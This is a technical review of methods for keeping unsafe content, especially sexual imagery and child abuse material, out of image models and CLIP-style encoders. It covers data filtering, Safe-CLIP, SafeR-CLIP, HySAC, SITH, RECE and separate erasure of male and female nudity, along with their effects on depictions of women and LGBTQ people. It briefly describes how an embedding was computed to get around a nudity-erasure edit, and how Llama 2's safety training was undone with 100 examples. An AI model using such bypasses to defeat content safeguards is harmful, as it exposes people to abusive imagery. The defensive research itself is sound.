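Removing one concept can also change how a generator depicts others. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) removed images of children from two datasets and trained generators on the rest. Human raters judged the women generated for the prompt "mother" to be older than those from the unfiltered models. Many photographs of young mothers include a child, so the filter removed them and left the older mothers. On one dataset, "mother" and "woman" also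 produced more paintings and other stylised pictures, although "woman" had not become harder to generate. Using a detector with fewer false alarms removed the age difference for "mother" and the stylised look for "woman" on that dataset, but made pictures of mothers more stylised on the other. Counting captions with "woman" or "mother" would not detect any of these changes, and a filter for sexual content could alter pictures of women in the same way.

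### Material that should not be used at all

It is wrong to train a model on images of child sexual abuse, or on intimate pictures shared without the subject's consent, regardless of what the model produces. Editing the trained model may stop it from reproducing these images, but by then the developer has already copied and used them. Of the methods in this report, only filtering keeps them out of training.

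Current filters miss some unsafe content. Hong and colleagues recount that the makers of LAION-5B withdrew the dataset in December 2023 after the researcher David Thiel identified thousands of images of child sexual abuse in it, some of which LAION's own detector had missed. Hong and colleagues also checked about 400,000 pairs from DataComp's pool, which had already passed a safety filter. They found 211 with sexually explicit captions, all from websites that an internet company had listed as unsafe for work. Of these, 11 also passed the match filter, including one whose caption described a hidden-camera recording of someone in the shower. At the same rate, the full pool of 12.8 billion pairs would contain nearly seven million explicit captions, of which about 350,000 would pass both filters. The second estimate is based on only 11 cases, so the true number could easily be half or nearly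 twice as large.

Known illegal images are easier to filter out. Child-protection organisations keep lists of digital fingerprints, or hashes, of these images, and a dataset builder can check every image against the lists. Because this method looks for particular pictures rather than a type of content, it almost never flags an ordinary photograph of a woman. It misses any image that is not yet on a list, and deleting the matches from a public dataset does not affect copies that people have already downloaded or models they have already trained. Deletion can also help someone with an old copy find the illegal images by comparing the two versions.

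Intimate images shared without consent are harder to find, because a classifier that sees only the picture cannot distinguish them from images shared with consent. To be reasonably sure of excluding them, a developer has to remove nearly all sexual images or accept only sources that can document consent. That is a good argument for a broad filter with a strict threshold, although such a filter also deletes the largest number of harmless pictures of women. Women are frequent targets of nonconsensual images, so they have an interest in both a strict filter and an accurate classifier.

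## Removing unsafe concepts from a trained model

Filtering the training data still leaves a model that can produce unsafe images, and a developer who starts from a published model such as CLIP cannot change its data. The remaining option is to change the trained model, either by retraining its encoders on examples of what to ignore or by finding the parts that carry unsafe content and editing only those. So far, retraining has reduced unsafe content much more, but it also does more damage to the rest of the model.

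### Safe-CLIP's paired examples

Poppi and colleagues trained Safe-CLIP, their modified version of CLIP, on sets of four items: a harmless image, its caption, an unsafe version of the caption and a matching unsafe image. The harmless pairs come from COCO. To write the unsafe captions, they trained the language model Llama 2 on 100 hand-checked examples, which was enough to undo its safety training. They then trained it further to favour rewrites that GPT-3.5 classified as unsafe and CLIP scored as close to the original. An image generator tuned for explicit content produced the unsafe images. The dataset, ViSU, has 165,000 sets of four. In a check of 1,000 sets, people judged 90 per cent of the unsafe captions and 73 per cent of the unsafe images to be unsafe.

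Training starts with two copies of CLIP. One stays frozen, with encoders $f_0$ for images and $g_0$ for text, and the other, with encoders $f$ and $g$, changes. Let $I$ and $T$ be a harmless image and caption, and $I^*$ and $T^*$ their unsafe versions. One loss moves unsafe inputs to where the frozen model places their harmless versions:

$$L_{\text{redirect}}=-\frac1N\sum_i\Big[\cos\big(g(T_i^*),g_0(T_i)\big)+\cos\big(f(I_i^*),f_0(I_i)\big)\Big]$$

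Another keeps harmless inputs where they were:

$$L_{\text{preserve}}=-\frac1N\sum_i\Big[\cos\big(g(T_i),g_0(T_i)\big)+\cos\big(f(I_i),f_0(I_i)\big)\Big]$$

Redirection and preservation each also have a contrastive loss that works across images and text. The redirection loss trains the model to match every unsafe caption with the right harmless image in the batch, and every unsafe image with the right harmless caption. The preservation loss trains it to match harmless images with their own captions, as in CLIP's original training. Because harmless embeddings change little, Stable Diffusion or LLaVA can use the new encoder without retraining.

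The main test used real images. Poppi and colleagues mixed 1,000 unsafe images with 10,000 random ones from LAION-400M, searched the mixture with unsafe captions, and counted how often the top result was unsafe:

| Source of the unsafe images | CLIP | Model trained on DataComp-1B | Safe-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet's training images | 57.1% | 55.6% | 8.4% |
| A list of pornographic web addresses | 55.2% | 49.7% | 9.8% |
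| SMID, a set covering harm and discrimination | 47.8% | 64.0% | 16.7% |

One image in eleven was unsafe, so picking at random would return an unsafe one 9.1 per cent of the time. Safe-CLIP is close to that figure in the first two rows. When someone asks for pornography, it now returns it about as often as random selection would, instead of more often.

The middle column leaves open how much a thorough filter of the training data would achieve. Cleaning seems to achieve almost nothing there, but the column compares Safe-CLIP with only one model, whose data was imperfectly filtered. Poppi and colleagues say that DataComp-1B "has undergone NSFW content cleaning" but don't describe how. Hong and colleagues found explicit captions in DataComp's pool after its safety filter, so a model trained on data from that pool may well have been trained on pornography. The DataComp model is also better at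 search in general, ranking the right harmless image first for 46.7 per cent of ViSU's harmless captions, compared with 36.8 for CLIP. A better search model should return an explicit image for an explicit query unless someone has trained it not to.

A fairer baseline in the study is a version trained only on the harmless pairs, without the redirection losses. Given an unsafe caption, this version ranked the matching harmless image in the top ten 30.4 per cent of the time, compared with 24.8 per cent for CLIP and 46.9 per cent for Safe-CLIP, so most of the change comes from the unsafe examples.

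Safe-CLIP's effect on image generation depends on the prompts. With its text encoder, the share of ViSU's unsafe prompts for which Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced unsafe images fell from 26.2 to 3.6 per cent. On I2P, whose prompts came from real users, the rate fell only from 35.7 to 22.2 per cent. GPT-3.5 classified 14 per cent of the I2P prompts as unsafe. Many of them therefore lead to unsafe images without unsafe wording, and an encoder trained to ignore explicit words has fewer of them to ignore.

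Poppi and colleagues point out that users can't disable their method by deleting a line of code, as they can with Stable Diffusion's safety checker. This protection is limited because the original CLIP is public and users can put it back. Poppi and colleagues also advise against removing all unsafe content from the original training data, since a model must learn a concept before it can be trained to ignore it. This advice conflicts with the case for keeping abuse images and nonconsensual pictures out of training.

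### What the retraining damages

*SafeR-CLIP* (Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues, 2025) found that Safe-CLIP had lost much of CLIP's ability to classify ordinary images, and attributed this to how the ViSU training data pairs unsafe captions with harmless ones. In one pair, the unsafe caption is "A deadly looking gun on a table next to a child", and the harmless one describes a cake on a table next to fruit. To represent the two captions similarly, the model has to ignore the child as well as the gun. The contrastive loss makes this worse by treating every other harmless caption in the batch as a wrong match, including any that mention a child at a table.

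SafeR-CLIP changes the partner and the loss. Before training, the frozen CLIP searches the dataset for the harmless caption $\hat T$ closest to each unsafe one. For the gun, it finds "A kid sitting at a table with some food". The loss for an unsafe image then compares only two captions:

$$\log\Big(1+e^{\cos(f(I^*),\,g_0(T^*))-\cos(f(I^*),\,g_0(\hat T))}\Big)$$

The loss falls as the image's embedding moves away from its unsafe caption and towards the harmless one, and it does not use any other harmless captions. Training begins with pairs that are already close and adds harder ones later, so the embeddings move gradually.

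Yousaf and colleagues built a better test, NSFWCaps, a set of 1,000 examples whose safe and unsafe captions match more closely than ViSU's (average similarity 0.81, compared with 0.62). They also retrained Safe-CLIP with their own settings, so its scores here differ from the original ones. The last two columns show how often an unsafe caption retrieved its harmless image first.

| | Average accuracy on 11 classification datasets | Harmless match, ViSU | Harmless match, NSFWCaps |
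|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.3% | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| Trained on harmless pairs only | 67.3% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Safe-CLIP | 52.2% | 14.5% | 35.4% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 60.2% | 27.9% | 79.5% |

Safe-CLIP loses 22 points of accuracy, and training on the harmless pairs alone accounts for seven of them. About a third of the loss therefore comes from further training on a narrow dataset. Redirecting unsafe content accounts for the other 15 points, which SafeR-CLIP reduces to seven. SafeR-CLIP's score on NSFWCaps is probably inflated, because the test pairs were selected for closeness in meaning and SafeR-CLIP trains on pairs selected in much the same way.

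SafeR-CLIP also did better than Safe-CLIP on real images. In Yousaf and colleagues' version of the search test, a NudeNet image ranked first for 99.6 per cent of unsafe queries with CLIP, 43.1 per cent with Safe-CLIP and 27.0 per cent with SafeR-CLIP. The figure for the original CLIP was only 57.1 per cent in the earlier study, so the two tests must differ in some way, and only comparisons within each are meaningful.

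Pairing unsafe captions with more similar harmless captions could also affect how the model represents gender. If the unsafe caption describes a naked woman on a beach, the closest harmless caption is likely to mention a woman on a beach, so the model learns to ignore the nakedness but still represent the woman. If the harmless caption were about a cake, the model would learn to ignore both.

### Keeping unsafe content recognisable

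A model that places pornographic pictures close to their harmless versions is a poor filter. *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces HySAC, a model that separates the two kinds of content and lets the user choose between them.

HySAC places its embeddings in hyperbolic space, a curved space in which the room available grows exponentially with distance from the centre. This suits hierarchies, where one general concept branches into many specific ones. The researchers treat an unsafe item as a more specific version of its harmless partner, so training arranges each set of four in order of distance from the centre:

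$$\text{safe caption}\;<\;\text{safe image}\;<\;\text{unsafe caption}\;<\;\text{unsafe image}$$

Each item also has a cone that opens away from the centre, and the next item in the chain has to lie inside it. The angle between the axis of the cone and its edge is

$$\omega(q)=\sin^{-1}\!\left(\frac{2K}{\sqrt{\kappa}\,\lVert q\rVert}\right)$$

where $\lVert q\rVert$ measures how far out the item lies, $\kappa$ sets the curvature and $K$ is 0.1. With $\kappa=1$, an item at 0.4 has a cone of 30 degrees on each side of its axis, and an item at 2 has one of about 6 degrees. General items can therefore contain many others and specific items only a few. A loss penalises every item that falls outside its partner's cone, while a contrastive loss keeps images and captions matched.

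The distance from the centre serves as a safety score. To get harmless results for an unsafe query, the system moves the query straight towards the centre until it reaches the typical distance of harmless content. The direction stays the same, which should preserve the rest of the meaning. A moderator who needs to find unsafe images can leave the query where it is or move it outwards.

Like a similarity score, this distance can differ unfairly between groups. For example, harmless pictures of women in swimwear might lie farther from the centre than those of men. Unsafe pictures may also be hard to distinguish from unusually specific ones, since distance from the centre represents both. Existing systems cannot simply adopt such a model, because Stable Diffusion and LLaVA were built for ordinary CLIP embeddings, and Yousaf and colleagues call embeddings of this kind incompatible with downstream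 applications for now.

### Editing directions inside attention heads

SITH, the method that Gentile and colleagues published in March 2026, needs no retraining and no unsafe examples. It looks for unsafe concepts in the weights of CLIP's image encoder. An attention head decides which positions in the image to read from, and a matrix $W$ determines what it copies from them. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into separate channels:

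$$W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_iv_i^{\top}$$

For a vector $x$ at some position in the image, channel $i$ measures how much of $x$ lies along the direction $u_i$ and adds $\sigma_i(x\cdot u_i)\,v_i$ to the running vector. The singular value $\sigma_i$ sets the channel's strength, so changing it strengthens or weakens that channel without affecting the others in the head. OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 has 64 channels per head, for a total of 4,096 in the last four layers.

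TextSpan describes a whole head using its outputs for many images. SITH instead describes each direction $v_i$ as a sum of a few words or phrases from ConceptNet, a list of 1.35 million concepts. It adds them one at a time, choosing the concept $\gamma$ with the highest score

$$r\cdot\gamma+\frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}\gamma\cdot\gamma_j$$

where $r$ is the part of $v_i$ that the concepts chosen so far, $S$, do not yet explain. The second term favours concepts that resemble those already chosen. Suppose the first choice is "red telephone" and $\lambda$ is 0.3. If "scarlet" matches the remainder at 0.30 and the first choice at 0.6, it scores 0.48. "Winter" might match the remainder slightly better, at 0.35, but the first choice at only 0.1, for a score of 0.38. SITH picks "scarlet", and the description stays readable.

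Gentile and colleagues used their method to describe one channel in the last layer as "pink red", "red telephone" and three similar phrases, and one in the layer before it as "late december", "winterwear" and other winter words. When they replaced the last layer's directions with such descriptions, classification accuracy hardly changed, so the descriptions capture most of what the channels contribute to that task. They call the method "data-free", although it uses the average embedding of a large image collection to correct for the gap between image and text embeddings.

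The choice of ConceptNet matters for safety because the makers of two shorter lists in common use had removed offensive terms. A method that lacks the word for a concept cannot find the channel that carries it. With ConceptNet as the word list, GPT-5-mini rated each channel from 1 to 5 for its connection with seven kinds of unsafe content. Gentile and colleagues switched off channels rated 4 or 5 by setting $\sigma_i$ to 0. For channels rated 3, they made a stronger change, setting $\sigma_i$ to −1 so that the channel writes the opposite of what it detects.

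The edits barely worked. The table shows how often the matching harmless item appeared among the top ten results from a pool of safe and unsafe items in ViSU:

| | Safe caption | Safe image | Unsafe caption | Unsafe image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 75.1% | 77.0% | 29.3% | 38.9% |
| OpenCLIP edited with SITH | 74.5% | 77.3% | 29.5% | 40.4% |
| Safe-CLIP (based on OpenAI's CLIP) | 69.2% | 73.9% | 46.3% | 62.3% |

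On unsafe captions, the edited model gains 0.2 points, or about ten of the test set's 5,000 queries. Gentile and colleagues' description of it as better than the original, "particularly when handling unsafe queries", is therefore only technically true. They also note that it beats Safe-CLIP on safe queries, but so does the unedited OpenCLIP.

The different starting models do not explain Safe-CLIP's lead. Poppi and colleagues also applied their training to a larger OpenCLIP model, ViT-H/14, and its score rose from 29.3 to 52.3 per cent for unsafe captions and from 37.7 to 61.4 per cent for unsafe images.

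*Unsafe Weights Manipulation*, which changes selected weights when the model is in use, may have similar limits. Yousaf and colleagues say that it improves safety only a little and does not carry over well between tasks, but they propose a rival method, so their assessment is not neutral.

### Why the same method worked for birds

Gentile and colleagues tested SITH on images of birds against misleading backgrounds. When they switched off the channels that GPT-5-mini connected with backgrounds or places, accuracy in the worst-affected group rose from 47.9 to 70.6 per cent. Switching off the same number of random channels lowered it to 45.1 per cent. Removing whole heads raised it to 68.0 per cent, so editing individual channels had only a small advantage. Gandelsman and colleagues' original edit of whole heads, which used averages instead of zeros, did slightly better than SITH.

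So the method can find and suppress something, but it failed with unsafe content. Gentile and colleagues do not explain why, though their set-up suggests several reasons.

An edit can change the results of the bird test much more easily than those of the search test. In the bird test, the model chooses between two labels, and a background that adds a little to the wrong label's score can make the model choose it. Weakening the background is enough to reverse many of these decisions. In the search test, the harmless image has to rank above nearly all the unsafe images that fit the caption, including the one made for that caption. If the edit removes half of what makes an image unsafe, that image may still be the best match.

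SITH edits only the image encoder, whereas Safe-CLIP changes both encoders. Leaving the text encoder unedited does not matter for the bird images, because their labels name only the birds, not the backgrounds. But the text encoder still represents the full meaning of an unsafe caption, so the caption remains a query for an unsafe image. This may be why the gain was larger when the query was an image, which passes through the edited encoder.

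Unsafe content may also be spread more widely through the network. *AEIOU* found it in many layers of CLIP's text encoder, and the same could be true for images. SITH doesn't edit the earlier layers or any of the MLPs, so information that reaches the embedding through them remains. The category is also broad. Harmless elements can combine to make a picture unsafe, and the channels for those elements may not have unsafe descriptions. Channels for backgrounds, by contrast, have obvious names such as "ocean beach".

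Finally, the search test measures more than safety. Erasing the gun from a picture of a gun next to a child leaves a child at a table, but ViSU's correct answer includes a cake, which erasing can't add. Safe-CLIP could learn how ViSU's captions correspond to their rewrites because it trained on 165,000 examples from the same source. A fairer comparison would count how often each model returns *any* unsafe image, as in Safe-CLIP's test on real pictures. It would also include random edits, which Gentile and colleagues tried for birds but not for unsafe content.

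If the unedited text encoder is the main obstacle, applying SITH to both encoders should help. However, more precise editing will not help if no small set of channels is specific to unsafe content.

### Erasing nudity mostly means erasing female nudity

In *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024) noticed that most methods for erasing nudity from image generators removed female nudity more thoroughly than male nudity.

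Their own method, RECE, edits the matrices through which a prompt influences the picture in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Let $W_0$ be such a matrix, $c$ the embedding of "nudity" and $c_0$ that of an empty prompt. An earlier method, UCE, finds a new matrix $W$ for which $Wc$ is close to $W_0c_0$, so that the generator treats "nudity" as if the user had typed nothing, while other concepts keep their effect. Gong and colleagues showed that this leaves a way around the edit. They calculated a different embedding $c'$ that makes the edited generator behave as "nudity" used to:

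$$\min_{c'}\;\sum_i\lVert W_ic'-W_{0,i}c\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert c'\rVert^2$$

The sum runs over all the edited matrices, and the last term keeps $c'$ small so that erasing it does little damage to other concepts. RECE erases $c'$ in the same way as $c$, then looks for the next such embedding, and repeats this a few times. The whole process takes about three seconds.

The researchers generated one image for each I2P prompt and counted the exposed body parts that NudeNet detected. The totals cover breasts or chests and genitalia. The other erasure methods in the table are older.

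| | Female, total | Male, total | Female genitalia | Male genitalia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 204 | 56 | 21 | 10 |
| ESD | 15 | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| UCE | 37 | 27 | 6 | 8 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 77 | 37 | 5 | 3 |
| SA | 48 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| CA | 7 | 19 | 1 | 10 |
| RECE | 8 | 10 | 0 | 4 |

RECE removed 96 per cent of the female body parts and 82 per cent of the male ones. The gap was wider for CA, at 97 and 66 per cent. SA removed a larger share of male nudity than of female nudity.

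Part of the gap could come from the definition of nudity, since most of the male detections are bare chests, which many people do not regard as nudity. The counts for genitalia avoid this problem and show the same gap, although the numbers are small. CA removed 20 of 21 detections for women and none of the 10 for men, and ESD, UCE and RECE also left a larger share of the male detections than of the female ones.

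Erasing the word "nudity" from an image generator leaves much of male nudity in place. Gong and colleagues attribute this to the generator associating the word almost entirely with naked women. When they made 60 images with the prompt "nudity", they found 89 female body parts and one male. The embeddings that RECE derives from the word have the same bias.

These results concern nude bodies and do not show that the edited generators draw fewer women or draw dressed women worse. Such damage is plausible, because an edit aimed at a mostly female concept could also affect what naked and dressed women have in common. Gong and colleagues tested ordinary pictures using 30,000 captions from COCO and found that images matched their captions almost as well after the edit (a CLIP score of 30.95, compared with 31.33 before). But that score is an average over all captions, so a loss limited to pictures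 of women might barely lower it.

### Removing "naked woman" and "naked man" separately

If the word "nudity" covers men poorly, a developer could treat male and female nudity as two concepts. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, May 2026) does this with a sparse autoencoder inside Stable Diffusion 1.4.

In an ordinary sparse autoencoder, similar concepts can share features, so removing one weakens the other. SAEParate adds a contrastive loss during training that makes feature activations similar for examples labeled with the same concept and dissimilar for examples labeled with different concepts. The loss gives more weight to the parts of the picture that correspond to the concept's words in the prompt, so that backgrounds count for less. SAEParate also adds a layer to the encoder, because a single layer could not separate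 the concepts well enough. To remove a concept, the researchers pick the features that respond to it most specifically and multiply their activations by a negative number while the generator produces an image.

The nudity test used an autoencoder trained on activations from 5,000 COCO captions and a few prompts containing "naked woman" or "naked man". NudeNet then counted exposed breasts or chests and genitalia in images generated from I2P's sexual prompts. "Removed" is the reduction in detections for the target gender, and "retained" is the share of detections for the other gender that remained, with a maximum of 100 per cent.

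| Method and target | Female detections | Male detections | Removed | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 340 | 14 | | |
| Ordinary autoencoder, "naked woman" | 253 | 19 | 25.6% | 100% |
| Ordinary autoencoder, "naked man" | 242 | 15 | 0% | 71.2% |
| SAEParate, "naked woman" | 89 | 14 | 73.8% | 100% |
| SAEParate, "naked man" | 266 | 0 | 100% | 78.2% |

Using the ordinary autoencoder to remove "naked man" left male nudity unchanged but removed more than a quarter of the female nudity, so the features it had found for naked men mainly affected female nudity. SAEParate separated the two much better, though removing "naked man" still reduced detections of female nudity by 22 per cent.

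The perfect scores for men are based on only 14 detections in the unedited generator, too few to tell whether a method removed all male nudity or just most of it. The scores for women are more reliable. Whether a method removes male or female nudity, "retained" refers only to nudity of the other gender, so a method could score 100 per cent and still change how the generator draws clothed women.

Separate features are more useful for correcting the imbalance that Gong and colleagues found than for removing only naked women, which few developers would want to do. A developer could suppress male nudity through its own features and adjust the strength for each gender. The method needs labelled examples of both concepts. Kim and colleagues tested it in a generator, so it is unclear whether it would separate the same concepts in CLIP's image encoder.

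### Ordinary pictures of women and LGBTQ people

Poppi and colleagues did not test how Safe-CLIP's training changes the way the model represents ordinary images of women or LGBTQ people. Yousaf and colleagues' average over 11 datasets fell by 22 points, which shows that the training affects far more than unsafe content. But most of those datasets show objects, animals, flowers or textures, so the drop does not show which groups of people are affected.

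In one published example from ViSU, the safe caption describes a black bear behind a log, and the unsafe version describes the bear in a sexual act with a woman. The redirection loss pulls the unsafe caption, which mentions a woman, towards the safe one, which does not. If the language model added women to its unsafe captions more often than men, Safe-CLIP may have learned to ignore the presence of a woman as well as the unsafe content.

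Same-sex couples face a similar risk. An intermediate version of the caption writer turned a caption about two ducks swimming in a pond into one about two men having sex, although the final version kept the ducks. If two men appear as a couple in ViSU's unsafe captions but hardly ever in the harmless ones from COCO, training gives the model little evidence that such a couple can be harmless. Poppi and colleagues warn that what their model treats as inappropriate may reflect the attitudes in Llama 2's training data.

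The preservation losses help with both problems, because COCO contains many everyday photographs of women and the model is trained to keep their embeddings unchanged. But the losses protect only the kinds of pictures that COCO includes. Pictures of swimwear, breastfeeding and two brides kissing are closer to the boundary between safe and unsafe, and are probably rarer in COCO.

Researchers with access to ViSU's text could start by counting how often women, men and same-sex couples appear in the harmless and unsafe captions. They could then measure how far the training moves a harmless photograph $I$:

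$$\text{shift}(I)=1-\cos\big(f(I),f_0(I)\big)$$

If photographs of men at the beach shift by 0.05 on average, and photographs of equally covered women in the same poses shift by 0.20, the model is treating the women more like unsafe content. A shift matters most if it changes what people can find. To test this, the same researchers could search a collection of wedding photographs for "two brides kissing" with the original and the retrained model, and compare how many correct pictures each returns.
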